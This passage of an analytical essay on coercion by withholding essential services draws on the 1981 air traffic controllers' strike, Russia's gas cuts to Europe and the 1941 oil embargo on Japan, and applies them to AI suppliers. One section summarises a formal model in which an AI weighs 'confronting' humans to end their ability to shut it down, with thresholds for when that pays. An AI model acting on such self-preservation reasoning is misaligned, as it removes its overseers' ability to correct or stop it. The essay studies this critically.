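If the substitution time is 10 days instead of 20, L falls to ½ × 10 × 10 = 50. With a 0.8 chance of a cutoff, the target expects to lose 40 by refusing, so it refuses even the smaller demand. It would refuse even if meeting the demand involved no other loss, because loss of face and the risk of further demands alone come to 45.

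The example assumes that the target makes steady progress from the first day. A town waiting for a single new power line might bear the full loss until the line was ready, and the coercer would keep much of its leverage for longer.

### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

American air traffic controllers appeared to be in a strong position when they went on strike on 3 August 1981. *More Than a Labor Dispute* describes an industry that carried 800,000 passengers a day, along with blood for hospitals and spare parts for carmakers. Their union, PATCO, expected its position to improve once the strike grounded the country's aircraft. Its leaders had agreed in June to raises of up to 11 percent, according to ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*, but the members had rejected the deal.

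About 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers, or two-thirds, walked out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, *Air Traffic Control System*. Georgetown University's *Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization* puts the initial number at nearly 13,000. Yet the Board found that the system could still handle 75 to 83 percent of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike.

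About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers kept the air traffic control system going. The ABA Journal reports that the airlines and the aviation authorities had planned in detail long before the strike, and that traffic was back to 75 percent of normal within two days. View from the Wing's *40th Anniversary Of The Air Traffic Controllers Strike*, a travel blog's account, gives a lower figure of 50 percent but argues that even this was enough that the government did not have to give in.

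President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return to work, and on 5 August he fired those who had stayed out. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), their employer, began hiring replacements on 17 August, according to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*. A writer at the aviation website Jetwhine (2026) recalls predicting that the government would win if traffic kept flowing for even a week.

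View from the Wing puts the time needed to restore full staffing at ten years. Finding substitutes took much less time, perhaps only two days, because the government needed only enough safe flights to make the strike bearable. NTSB investigators surveyed 45 facilities that August and September, interviewed about 220 controllers and supervisors, and concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedures to keep the system running.

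Spare capacity can look larger than it is. Time's *Turbulence in the Tower*, a report from the first days of the strike, put the pool of military controllers at 10,000, but the armed forces could lend only about 700 without cutting back their own flights. The first military controllers to arrive had to study civilian procedures before starting work. Most of the replacements were supervisors and non-strikers who already knew the system. The British government had no comparable group to run Northern Ireland's power stations in 1974.

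That difference probably mattered a great deal, but there were others. Reagan seems to have been more determined to defeat the controllers than Wilson was to save power-sharing. UTA Libraries cites an account in which the public blamed the union for the disruption, whereas many Protestants in Northern Ireland sympathised with the strikers. The union had also thought the strike could work only if every member took part, and some did not.

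### Russia's gas cuts to Europe

Russia's pressure on Europe's gas supply began so gradually that many people didn't recognise it. By 2019, Russia provided more than 45 percent of the European Union's gas, according to the International Energy Agency's *Gas Market Lessons from the 2022-2023 Energy Crisis* (2025). In 2021, the Russian gas company Gazprom failed to refill the European storage sites it controlled, and in the last quarter of that year Russian pipeline deliveries were about 25 percent lower than a year earlier.

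Commentators offered technical, commercial and legal explanations for the shortfall. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, argue that these explanations kept policy makers and the public from feeling any urgency. Gas prices rose during the year from below €20 to nearly €150 per megawatt-hour.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Western governments responded with sanctions. On 31 March, President Putin decreed that foreign buyers must pay for gas in roubles. Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria when they refused. In June it reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 percent. It then reduced the flow to about 20 percent, and on 31 August stopped it completely. Underwater explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later.

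Russian pipeline gas exports to Europe fell by half in 2022. S&P Global (2022) recorded a peak price of €319.98 per megawatt-hour on 26 August, more than sixteen times the price at the start of 2021. The IEA's figures show where Europe found other gas.

| Source of gas | Change in deliveries to Europe in 2022, in billion cubic metres |
|---|---|
| Russian pipelines | −83 |
| Norwegian pipelines | +4 |
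| Azerbaijani pipelines | +3 |
| Algerian and Libyan pipelines | −4 |
| Liquefied natural gas (LNG), which travels by ship | +64 |

Lower consumption made up much of the difference. European gas demand fell by 14 percent.

Europe got its extra LNG largely by outbidding other importers, because world supply grew by only 25 billion cubic metres that year. Poorer Asian countries that relied on the same market had to cut their gas consumption by about 7 percent. Europe could replace so much Russian gas so quickly partly because it was rich. A poorer target with the same alternative suppliers might have been unable to afford their gas.

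### Why Germany's economy did not collapse

Germany seemed especially vulnerable. Before the invasion, it bought about 55 percent of its gas from Russia and had no LNG import terminal of its own. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cutoff could cause the worst economic crisis since the Second World War, and two studies predicted a 12 percent fall in output. Moll, Schularick, Zachmann and several co-authors had predicted a loss of 1 to 3 percent in the first year. Their 2023 paper is partly a defence of that forecast, but the economic data support it. German output grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022 and shrank only slightly that winter.

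The cutoff removed gas equal to 41 percent of Germany's normal consumption. Other countries supplied more gas, partly through LNG terminals in the Netherlands, and Germany used about 20 percent less than usual between July 2022 and March 2023. Industry reduced its use by 26 percent and households by 17 percent. At its main German site, BASF sharply cut production of ammonia, which requires a lot of gas, and replaced it with supplies from its plants abroad and from other producers.

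Moll and colleagues use a simple model to explain why losing a vital input can do limited damage. If g is the fraction of the normal gas supply that remains, output as a fraction of normal is

[α × g^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here α is the importance of gas in production, which they put at 1 percent, and σ measures how easily other inputs can replace gas. When σ is 0, nothing can replace gas, and output falls in proportion to the gas supply. The losses below for a 20 percent fall in gas supply are their figures, and those for a 50 percent fall follow from the same formula.

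| Ease of substitution (σ) | Output lost if gas falls by 20% | Output lost if gas falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 20% | 50% |
| 0.05 (very low) | 2.7% | 36% |
| 1 (high) | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Even a very limited ability to substitute prevents most of the damage from a moderate shortage. It helps much less with a severe one, and when σ is below 1, output falls to zero if the input disappears completely. Germany's experience therefore suggests that an economy can cope with losing a fifth of a supply, but it doesn't show that a city could cope with losing all its electricity.

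Substitution also becomes easier with time. A glassmaker probably can't convert a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but German firms made that change when they had enough time. Moll and colleagues argue that managers tend to overestimate the damage from a cutoff because they see how hard it is to replace gas in their own factories. They have less reason to notice that their customers can import the finished product.

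Government policy can speed up or slow adaptation. Germany paid households and firms a sum based on their past gas consumption instead of capping prices, so they still saved the full market price of every unit they did not use.

### Did the gas cuts change European policy?

Russia may have gained more from the fear of a cutoff than from the cutoff itself. Moll and colleagues write that many people thought Germany took a softer line on sanctions and support for Ukraine, partly because it feared losing Russian gas. They believe its leaders overestimated their dependence. They calculate that even if the gas had stopped at the end of March 2022 and Germans had used as much gas as they actually did, Germany would have finished the next winter with its storage about 25 percent full, instead of the actual 65 percent or so.

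After Russia cut gas supplies, it had less left to withhold. The Russian share of the EU's pipeline gas fell from 40 percent in 2021 to about 11 percent in 2024, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU approves plan to phase out Russian gas imports by 2028* (2025). The EU then decided to give up the rest through a regulation that took effect in February 2026 and bans imports under long-term LNG contracts from January 2027 and under long-term pipeline contracts by November 2027 (European Parliament's *Phasing out Russian natural gas imports*). In November 2026 the EU's energy chief said the ban would go ahead regardless of the outcome of peace talks between the United States and Russia, according to Euronews' *EU won't return to Russian energy regardless of peace talks* (2026).

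Europe has still not replaced all its Russian gas. Euronews' *Endspurt vor dem Stopp* (2026) put the EU's bill for Russian LNG at about €10 billion as the ban approached. The regulation behind the ban lets the European Commission suspend it for up to four weeks in an emergency. As in the air traffic controllers' case, the target could resist long before it had a complete replacement.

The gas cuts are an imperfect test of coercion. Apart from payment in roubles, Russia's terms for restoring supplies were unclear. It cut off some countries while offering Germany gas through a new pipeline, Nord Stream 2. Moll and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to divide Europe. After the explosions, Russia could not have restored the flow through Nord Stream 1 even if Germany had given in. Europe might also have resisted a longer or deeper cutoff because it cared so much about the war.

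Russia also lost sales because of the cuts. The IEA notes that the gas Russia withheld from Europe had no route to other markets. High prices could make up for some of the lost sales while the shortage lasted, but Russia could not count on high prices once its customers had found other suppliers.

### Does automation make substitution faster or slower?

Software can be one of the easiest things to replace. If a company uses an AI model to summarise documents, it may be able to send the same documents to a rival model with only small changes to its own programs. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a poor test of how easily customers can switch to a rival, because they could fall back on older models from the same supplier.

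Switching takes longer when a model is part of a larger system. A hospital would have to check that a new model read its records correctly and made no dangerous new mistakes. It might also need to move data, retrain staff and get approval from a regulator. An organisation can do most of this work in advance by keeping a second model tested and ready, though it has to repeat some of the work whenever either model changes.

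Rival suppliers help a target only if the coercer doesn't control them too. Just Security reports that American institutions produced 40 notable AI models, compared with three from Europe. A European hospital could escape pressure from one American company by switching to another, but that wouldn't protect it from an American government order covering both. Governments are trying to widen their choice of suppliers. France's defence ministry, for instance, has hired the French company Mistral AI to build a model that runs on French servers.

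A large cutoff could also send many customers to the same few rivals at once. Those rivals can open new accounts faster than they can add the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need. The customers would then have to compete for limited capacity, as gas importers did in 2022, and the poorest might go without.

Physical equipment usually takes much longer to replace than software. Just Security points out that China controls about 90 percent of the refining of rare earths, a group of metals used in chips and data centres. But equipment already in place can protect its owner, since an installed solar panel produces power for 25 to 30 years even if the country that made it stops selling more.

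Services are harder to stockpile than fuels. After the oil crisis of 1973, industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency and agreed to hold emergency oil reserves. Countries cannot store payment processing in the same way. The nearest equivalent is a backup system, which costs money to maintain even when nobody needs it.

The air traffic controllers' strike failed largely because thousands of other people could still do the work. If software had been directing the aircraft for twenty years, the FAA might have had few supervisors with recent practice and no non-striking controllers. Automation could therefore make substitutes take longer to find, even if the software were easy to replace, because people could not fill in meanwhile.

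Medicine offers some early evidence on how automation affects skills. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The researchers looked at 1,443 patients whose colonoscopies were done without AI, in the three months before and after the tool arrived. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the AI arrived and 22.4 percent afterward, according to Human-AI Coevolution's *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence*. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that every doctor in the study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

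The computer scientist Venet Osmani offered other possible explanations. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, and he said the extra workload might have affected detection (Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*). He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits instead.

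The difference between lost skills and changed habits matters to a target deciding whether to yield, because people can probably recover a habit faster than they can relearn a skill. Either could make the first days of a cutoff worse. The study found a decline of only about a fifth, and it covers one task over a short period. It can't show what would happen to workers who had used AI for ten years, or to new ones who had never learned to do the work without it.

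Manual skill may not be enough. A few hundred clerks could process urgent payments by hand, but not a large country's normal daily volume. Staff would also need to know which payments were urgent, where the paper records were and who could approve exceptions. They learn much of this by running a particular system, and new software doesn't supply it. If the target held regular drills without the automated system, it would preserve some of this knowledge and learn how long it could hold out.

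## Fear of escalation, and targets that fight back instead

A target that has practised living without a service knows roughly how much harm the first days of a cutoff would do. It may still yield at once if it expects something much worse to follow, which is why George and Simons stress fear of escalation. But fear can also lead a target to attack, as it led Japan to do in December 1941, little more than four months after the United States stopped selling it oil.

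### How large the harm is and how likely it seems

The condition depends on both the size (L) and the credibility (p) of the threatened harm in the inequality p × L > D + F + q × R. A threat can fail because either is too small.

Khrushchev had reason to fear escalation in October 1962. According to George and Simons, the build-up of American combat forces in the southern states and the shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane evidently convinced him that stronger action might be close. He had also authorised Soviet commanders in Cuba to use tactical nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded, so an invasion could have become a nuclear war without further orders from him.

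In 1965, North Vietnam's leaders thought they could eventually win a war against American troops, so escalation did not look worse to them than giving up the South. Johnson did not want to order all-out air attacks that might bring in China and the Soviet Union. George and Simons think this may be why he avoided an ultimatum, which North Vietnam could have exposed as a bluff.

Threatening a larger harm can make a threat less believable. Suppose a company threatens to cut off all of a city's electricity. The city would lose 100, but it sees only a 0.3 chance that the company would do it, because deaths in the city's hospitals would turn the whole country against the company. The city's expected loss is 30. A threat to cut off half the supply might mean a loss of 50, and the city might see a 0.8 chance of that, for an expected loss of 40. The company could therefore win a bigger concession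 with the smaller threat.

### What carrying out the threat costs the coercer

A supplier that cuts off a customer loses that customer's payments and some of its other customers' goodwill. It may also lose things it needs. AI Impacts describes this danger for an AI system that destroys the people who run its power plants and make its chips.

Suppose the coercer would lose 60 by carrying out a cutoff, the demand is worth 50 to it, and the cutoff has a 0.6 chance of winning the demand. Its average gain is 0.6 × 50 = 30, so carrying out the threat leaves it with a net loss of 30. A target that can work this out will doubt the threat. If it lowers p, its estimate of the chance of a cutoff, from 0.8 to 0.3, its expected loss from refusing falls from 80 to 30. It then refuses even the smaller demand from the earlier example, because it would lose 75 by complying.

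The coercer might still act for the sake of its reputation. Suppose it wants the same concession, worth 50, from each of ten other customers, and one cutoff would make each of them 10 percentage points more likely to yield later. That gain is worth 10 × 0.1 × 50 = 50, which more than covers the loss of 30. A supplier with many customers may therefore be more willing to cut one off than it would be if it considered only that customer. But the other customers might also respond by looking for a new supplier, and then its losses from the cutoff would exceed 60. A coercer that wants only one thing from one target gains nothing from this kind of reputation.

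Political scientists disagree about whether high costs to the coercer make its threats more or less credible. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that American threats became less convincing after the Cold War because drones, contractors and deficit spending had made force cheap. Even a government that cares little about a dispute can make a cheap threat, so the target can't judge the government's resolve from it.

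Sechser doubts this in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*. Chamberlain finds that American threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards, but from only 19 cases. Sechser thinks three of the Cold War successes are questionable, and without them the Cold War rate is 27 percent. He also questions why anyone would doubt that a government will take an action that requires little sacrifice. In his view, Qaddafi held out in 2011 because he knew the United States was unwilling to bear the burden of a ground war in Libya. President Obama had said publicly that he would send no ground troops.

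The two arguments partly concern different kinds of loss to the coercer. Sacrifices it has already made to prepare its threat let the target infer that it cares, whereas losses it would suffer only by carrying out the threat give it a reason to back down. The losses from a cutoff mostly begin when the cutoff does, so Sechser's view seems to fit service-denial threats better. Coercers sometimes try to overcome this incentive to back down by arranging for the harm to follow automatically unless the target complies, or by creating a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.

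### How the 1941 oil embargo became total

In 1941, the United States could easily afford to stop selling oil to Japan, and doing so would weaken a likely enemy, but Japan might respond dangerously.

*Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) reports that Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, and that 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States, which produced 63 percent of the world's supply. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, produced only 3 percent, but that was enough to meet Japan's needs, and no other alternative was as convenient.

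Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and the United States increased its pressure in stages. The Roosevelt administration let its trade treaty with Japan lapse in January 1940. That July it banned sales of high-octane aviation fuel and some scrap metal, and over the next six months it added all scrap iron, then steel, then copper. It kept selling Japan other kinds of oil. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, a 1941 State Department paper, explains the restraint. American commanders had advised that the United States was not ready to fight in the Atlantic and the Pacific at once, and officials thought an embargo might push Japan into attacking British or Dutch territory.

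Japan used the time to buy fuel. Another State Department paper warned that Japan's gasoline imports for the year would be at least three times the normal pre-war amount if officials granted the licences it had applied for.

In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, a French colony from which they could reach British Malaya and the East Indies. Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets. The White House (1941) announced that the order brought all trade involving Japanese interests under government control. According to Record, Roosevelt told Interior Secretary Harold Ickes that he wanted a noose around Japan's neck that he could jerk now and then. For months he had resisted advice from Ickes and other cabinet members to take harsher measures, Prologue Magazine reports.

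After the freeze, a Japanese buyer needed a State Department export licence and a Treasury permit to pay with frozen dollars, so officials who wanted a total embargo could get one by approving nothing. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* says that a committee of three, dominated by Dean Acheson, controlled the licences while Roosevelt was at a conference off Newfoundland and Secretary of State Cordell Hull was on holiday. A State Department record from the period shows that officials postponed decisions even on fur waste and pencil slats. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade.

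Scholars disagree about how deliberate the oil embargo was. *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (안, 2024), a Korean study of the asset freeze, summarises the two standard accounts, both of which hold that Roosevelt meant some oil to keep flowing. The historian Anderson blames a "bureaucratic tangle", while Jonathan Utley blames Acheson for acting on his own authority. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy that began soon after the First World War.

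Whoever started the embargo, Roosevelt let it stand, although he had said two days after the freeze that cutting off the oil would drive Japan to attack the East Indies. Record offers three possible reasons. A reversal might have looked like a retreat, Roosevelt may have come to think a Japanese advance was inevitable, and he needed the cabinet's hardliners to support his policy in Europe.

Some officials had also become less worried. Bacon wrote that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June had made Japan less likely to attack the East Indies promptly, because a Pacific war would leave Japan open to attack from all sides. Acheson thought that "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, disagreed and warned in early November that Japan might risk national suicide rather than yield to foreign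 pressure.

### Why Japan chose war

In return for restoring trade, the United States demanded that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw its troops from Indochina and China. Japanese leaders feared that the United States would next demand they give up Manchuria, and Record thinks they had reason to worry about Korea and Formosa (now Taiwan) as well. In the inequality, both D and q × R were enormous. If Japan had complied, it would still have depended on American oil and would have been less able to refuse the next demand.

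Holding out also looked ruinous. Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, or less if it fought a major campaign. On 6 September Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the planning board, told a conference held before the Emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict wartime limits on civilian use. Japan's navy also expected American shipbuilding to leave it further behind, with its tonnage falling from 70 percent of the American navy's in 1941 to 30 percent by 1944.

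Japan's leaders could give up most of their empire, wait until their ships could no longer sail, or seize the oil of the East Indies. They believed an advance south would bring war with the United States, so they struck first, attacking Pearl Harbor mainly to protect the flank of their conquests in Southeast Asia.

Few of Japan's leaders expected to win a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, had said that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. According to a paper for the September conference, an American surrender was almost impossible to expect, but Japan could hope that American public opinion would change, perhaps after early Japanese victories or the defeat of Britain.

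Record concludes that both pride and the threat of economic destruction led Japan to choose war. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, said that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and that surrender would bring spiritual ruin too.

George and Simons think the size of the American demand was the critical factor. In late November, the administration considered a more limited interim arrangement but chose to restate its full principles. George and Simons wonder how Japan's civilian leaders would have responded to the milder offer, though they note that some people regard the war as inevitable. Noguchi (2007), in *Theory of Power Shifts and the Pacific War*, argues that only the changing balance of power can explain why war came when it did. The embargo may still have affected the timing, since it sped up Japan's decline relative to the United States.

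The United States also used up its best threat when it imposed the embargo in July. Japan could no longer hope to secure its oil through restraint alone, and the Americans had little left to threaten except war.

### Four ways an ultimatum can go wrong

George and Simons identify four risks of issuing an ultimatum, based on their own cases and a survey of older ones. The last column applies each risk to a cutoff of essential services.

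| What the target may do | Example | How it might happen with a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse because it thinks the threat is a bluff | American officials feared this from Saddam Hussein in 1990 | A city lets the deadline pass because it thinks the supplier needs its payments |
| Refuse because yielding would be humiliating or politically ruinous | Probably one of Saddam Hussein's reasons | A government could afford the concession but can't be seen to make it |
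| Believe the threat and go to war | Japan in 1941 | A government seizes the service before the deadline |
| Accept only in part, or with conditions | American officials feared this from Saddam Hussein in January 1991 | A company meets half the demand and asks for the service to continue during talks |

A coercer can make its threat more credible to avoid seeming to bluff, but that doesn't make yielding less humiliating. It can also make an attack more likely, because a target that believes the threat has less reason to wait. Partial acceptance is especially awkward for a coercer that would lose a lot from a cutoff, because it has to decide whether the rest of its demand is worth that loss.

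### When the target can use force

So far, the target in the worked example could only yield or hold out. Suppose it can also use force to seize or replace the service, with a total loss of 70, including the risk of failure. The other figures are the same as in the first section, where yielding means a loss of 85.

| Chance of a cutoff (p) | Cost of holding out | Cost of yielding | Cost of using force | Target's choice |
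|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 85 | 70 | hold out |
| 0.8 | 80 | 85 | 70 | use force |
| 1.0 | 100 | 85 | 70 | use force |

If this target couldn't use force, it would yield once it put the chance of a cutoff, p, above 0.85. Because it can, it holds out when p is below 0.7 and uses force when p is higher, so it never yields. Threatening greater harm doesn't help the coercer, because that raises the expected loss from holding out without reducing the loss from yielding. The coercer has to bring the loss from yielding below 70, for instance by reducing the demand D from 40 to less than 25.

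A target government is likely to lose least by using force when the service's equipment and operators are on its own territory. Even then, seizing a service is easier than running it, as the power workers' strike in Northern Ireland showed. If the service depends on software and staff in another country, the government might lose far more by using force than from the cutoff.

The figure of 70 is also only the target's estimate. Japan captured the East Indies, but its leaders badly misjudged how long Americans would be willing to fight, and they lost the whole empire they had gone to war to keep.

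### A model of acting first

If the target might attack, the coercer has a reason to strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies this problem with a mathematical model of an AI system and the people who can switch it off.

In the model, the AI receives one unit of reward in every period in which it runs normally. In each period there is a chance, s, that people will shut it down permanently. The AI can instead "confront" them, which means ending their power to shut it down. Confrontation always succeeds. It costs the AI one period's reward and a further one-time amount, C. The AI values a reward in the next period at a fraction β of the same reward now, so a patient AI has a β close to 1. It gains by confronting people if

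C < β/(1 − β) − 1/(1 − β(1 − s))

The first term on the right is the value of running safely for ever from the next period. The second is the value of continuing under the risk of shutdown.

| Patience (β) | Chance of shutdown per period (s) | Highest cost (C) worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | none |

A very patient AI would give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to escape a 1 percent risk of shutdown per period. If an AI's goals forbid it to harm or disobey people, Saklakov assigns it an enormous penalty for confrontation (C), so it never confronts them.

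Saklakov then lets people choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. He argues that trust and cooperation can last only if the AI would lose by confronting people. Otherwise, people will foresee the danger and act before the AI does. People also have to know the AI's incentives, or they might shut down a harmless system because they wrongly suspected it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that confrontation always succeeds. If it succeeds only with probability w, and failure means permanent shutdown, the first term on the right must be multiplied by w. The patient AI in the table will then confront people only if 99 × w exceeds 50.25, so it won't confront them, however low the cost, if its chance of success is below about 51 percent.

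The model's fixed chance of shutdown, s, is a more serious weakness because it applies even when people choose to trust the AI. If people truly trusted the AI, s would be zero and the formula would give a threshold of −1, so the AI would lose by confronting them even if C were zero. The model may therefore rule out peace too readily, though people might find it hard to convince an AI that they would never change their minds.

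The model contains no demands or bargaining, so it describes a fight rather than coercion. But it shows how preparing a defence can backfire. If β is 0.99, raising the chance of shutdown from 0.1 to 1 percent per period raises the largest loss worth accepting from about 8 to about 49. A government that answers a threatened cutoff by preparing to switch off the system might therefore provoke the system into acting sooner. The threat also gives the government a reason to act before the deadline. But if the government can't run the service without the system, a first strike is less attractive because switching the system off would cause the loss the government fears.

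### Does hurting civilians make governments yield?

Many targets cannot seize the service or disable the coercer, so they have to decide how much hardship their people can bear. Pape found that punishment from the air rarely if ever works, which gives coercers little reason to expect hardship to make a target give in.

One apparent exception is Linebacker II, the American bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in 1972, because North Vietnam signed a peace agreement soon afterwards. Sechser points out that North Vietnam had accepted almost identical terms three months earlier, and he quotes Pape's judgment that the bombing made "no substantial difference" to the terms. To the extent that the strikes worked, Pape credits the damage they did to North Vietnam's conventional military strategy, not fear of further punishment.

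Others read the evidence differently. Chamberlain counts Linebacker II as a success. The political scientist Patrick Bratton does not, but he does count Japan's surrender in 1945 as successful coercion, which came days after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By then Japan had lost most of its navy and the Soviet Union had just attacked it, so military defeat could also explain the surrender. Bombing often hurts civilians and armies at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which kind of damage mattered. If governments bomb cities mainly after everything else has failed, the record may also contain too many stubborn opponents, as the counts of coercive threats do.

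Japan's response to the oil embargo suggests that Pape's conclusion applies to at least some cutoffs. Suzuki's forecast assumed strict limits on civilian fuel, so the government was ready to make civilians go without to keep its forces supplied. Yoshimichi Hara, who spoke for the Emperor at the conferences, said he was reluctant to impose more hardship on the people but saw no alternative to war. Serving officers held most of the seats at the meetings where Japan's leaders set policy. Europe's governments likewise kept supporting Ukraine during the 2022 gas cuts.

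Some services are harder to ration than fuel. A government can reserve its last oil for the army, but it can't easily run a national payment system for soldiers alone. Officials who can't shift the hardship onto other people may be more willing to yield. After a cutoff, the public may also blame its own leaders for relying on a single supplier, whereas after an air raid it has an obvious enemy to blame. Both differences might make a cutoff more effective than bombing, but so far they are only plausible guesses.

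### Does withholding provoke less resistance than violence?

A target may see a cutoff as a hostile act. The clearest evidence is the 1941 embargo, which Japan's leaders saw as an act of war although the Americans had not fired a shot at Japan. Record thinks they had considerable reason to. Schelling called Truman's threat to de Gaulle "nonhostile" pressure, but that description does not fit cutoffs in general, so a coercer that withholds a service may not run less risk of retaliation than one that uses force.

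The earlier American sanctions fit Schelling's view better. For a year before the freeze, the United States withheld aviation fuel and one industrial material after another, and Japan did not attack. Japan's leaders turned to war when they expected their ships and factories to stop. The amount of harm therefore seems to have mattered more than the fact that withholding caused it. Violence also does not always provoke more violence straight away. After the American air strikes of 1986, Qaddafi retreated to his desert quarters and stayed quiet for several months.

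Withholding may still delay a violent response. The United States froze Japanese assets in July 1941, more than four months before Pearl Harbor, and the two countries' diplomats kept talking. If the United States had bombed Japanese bases instead, Japan would probably have hit back much sooner. The delay left time for a settlement, but also for Japan to prepare its attack.

The demand and the available alternatives probably explain more of why de Gaulle and Japan's leaders responded differently. Truman asked de Gaulle to give up one valley, and de Gaulle could not have replaced his American supplies by fighting Americans. Roosevelt's administration asked Japan to give up most of what it had conquered since 1937, and Japan's army had oilfields within reach. A coercer that controls a hospital's software or a city's electricity can't count on a mild response just because it uses no weapons.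 If patients die during the cutoff, the public may see little difference between the cutoff and an armed attack.

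## Whether the target can yield safely and without humiliation

A target that can neither win a fight nor outlast a cutoff may still refuse to yield. It may doubt that yielding will end the pressure, or its leaders may not survive the disgrace. A convincing *assurance* removes the doubt, and *face-saving* reduces the disgrace. The two can conflict, because a secret settlement is less embarrassing but leaves nobody to hold the coercer to its promise.

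In the first section's worked example, the target refused because it expected to lose 80 by refusing and 85 by yielding. If a believable promise lowers the chance of further demands, q, from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected loss from yielding falls to 40 + 15 + 0.1 × 60 = 61. If the coercer instead lowers the loss of face, F, from 15 to 5, the expected loss from yielding falls to 40 + 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 75. Either change makes the target yield without a stronger threat or a smaller demand. Smaller changes would also be enough, since the target yields once q falls below about 0.42 or F below 10.

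The target may also fear that it will be cut off even if it complies. Suppose q is only 0.1, but the target sees a 20% chance of losing the service after complying. Its expected loss from yielding is then 61 + 0.2 × 100 = 81, so it refuses again.

### Why power weakens promises

An electricity company that is strong enough to threaten a city once can do so again. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses this problem to explain why states often fail to coerce much weaker opponents. A target may resist even a threat it fully believes, because giving in could earn it a reputation for yielding and invite more threats. The coercer could compensate the target with a side payment or a smaller demand, but *Goliath's Curse* argues that military strength creates information problems that make this harder.

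However, resistance uses up resources. Treisman (2004) argues that a state facing several possible challengers may do better to appease one of them, because a fight would leave it less able to deter the others. A city that can afford to replace only one of its suppliers might likewise give in to the first one that threatens it and save its money for a worse threat.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro give a simpler reason for resisting, which is that a target gains nothing by complying if it expects intolerable demands either way. They argue that power makes a coercer's threats more believable but its promises less so. A strong coercer therefore needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its bargains and not asking compliant targets for more.

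They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read a story set in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. They then advised the government on how to respond. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more.

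The estimates below account for differences such as age, education and party. The first two rows use scales from 0 to 4, and the last uses a four-point scale.

| Respondents' view | Effect of China being stronger | Effect of China having kept its earlier deal |
|---|---|---|
| China will carry out its threat if refused | +0.45 | no clear effect |
| China will leave American forces alone if it gets the islands | −0.21 | +0.35 |
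| The United States should resist | −0.20 | −0.25 |

China's greater power weakened the promise, but it strengthened the threat about twice as much, so respondents were more willing to give in to a stronger China. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

The effects are modest. Whether China had kept its earlier deal explained only about 2 percent of the variation in respondents' trust in its promise. The respondents were also members of the public with nothing at stake, advising on islands that another country ran. But random assignment makes it fairly clear that the two details caused the differences, and no comparison of historical crises can show causation as clearly.

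Cebul and colleagues suggest that extra power could backfire if the threat is already credible. In the worked example, if a stronger coercer raises p, the perceived chance of a cutoff, from 0.8 to 0.85 and q from 0.5 to 0.6, refusing costs the target 85 and yielding costs 91. The target then has slightly more reason to refuse than before. A coercer that starts with a weak threat gains much more. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and q from 0.1 to 0.4, the cost of refusing rises from 30 to 80 and the cost of yielding from 61 to 79, so the target gives in. Someone who already controls a city's electricity would probably gain more from improving their promise to the target than from increasing the threat.

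### How a sincere coercer can break its word

Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* points out that a coercer, unlike a peaceful neighbour, can't reassure its target that it means no harm, because the target must believe both that the threat is real and that complying will avert it. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, calls the resulting trade-off the "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that strengthen a threat weaken the promise not to carry it out if the target complies. Governments seem to give the promise little thought. Pauly counted an average of thirteen times more threats than coercive assurances in American national security strategy documents published since 1987.

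Some coercers never intend to keep their promises, but Pauly argues that sincere ones can also end up punishing a target that has complied. He gives three main reasons:

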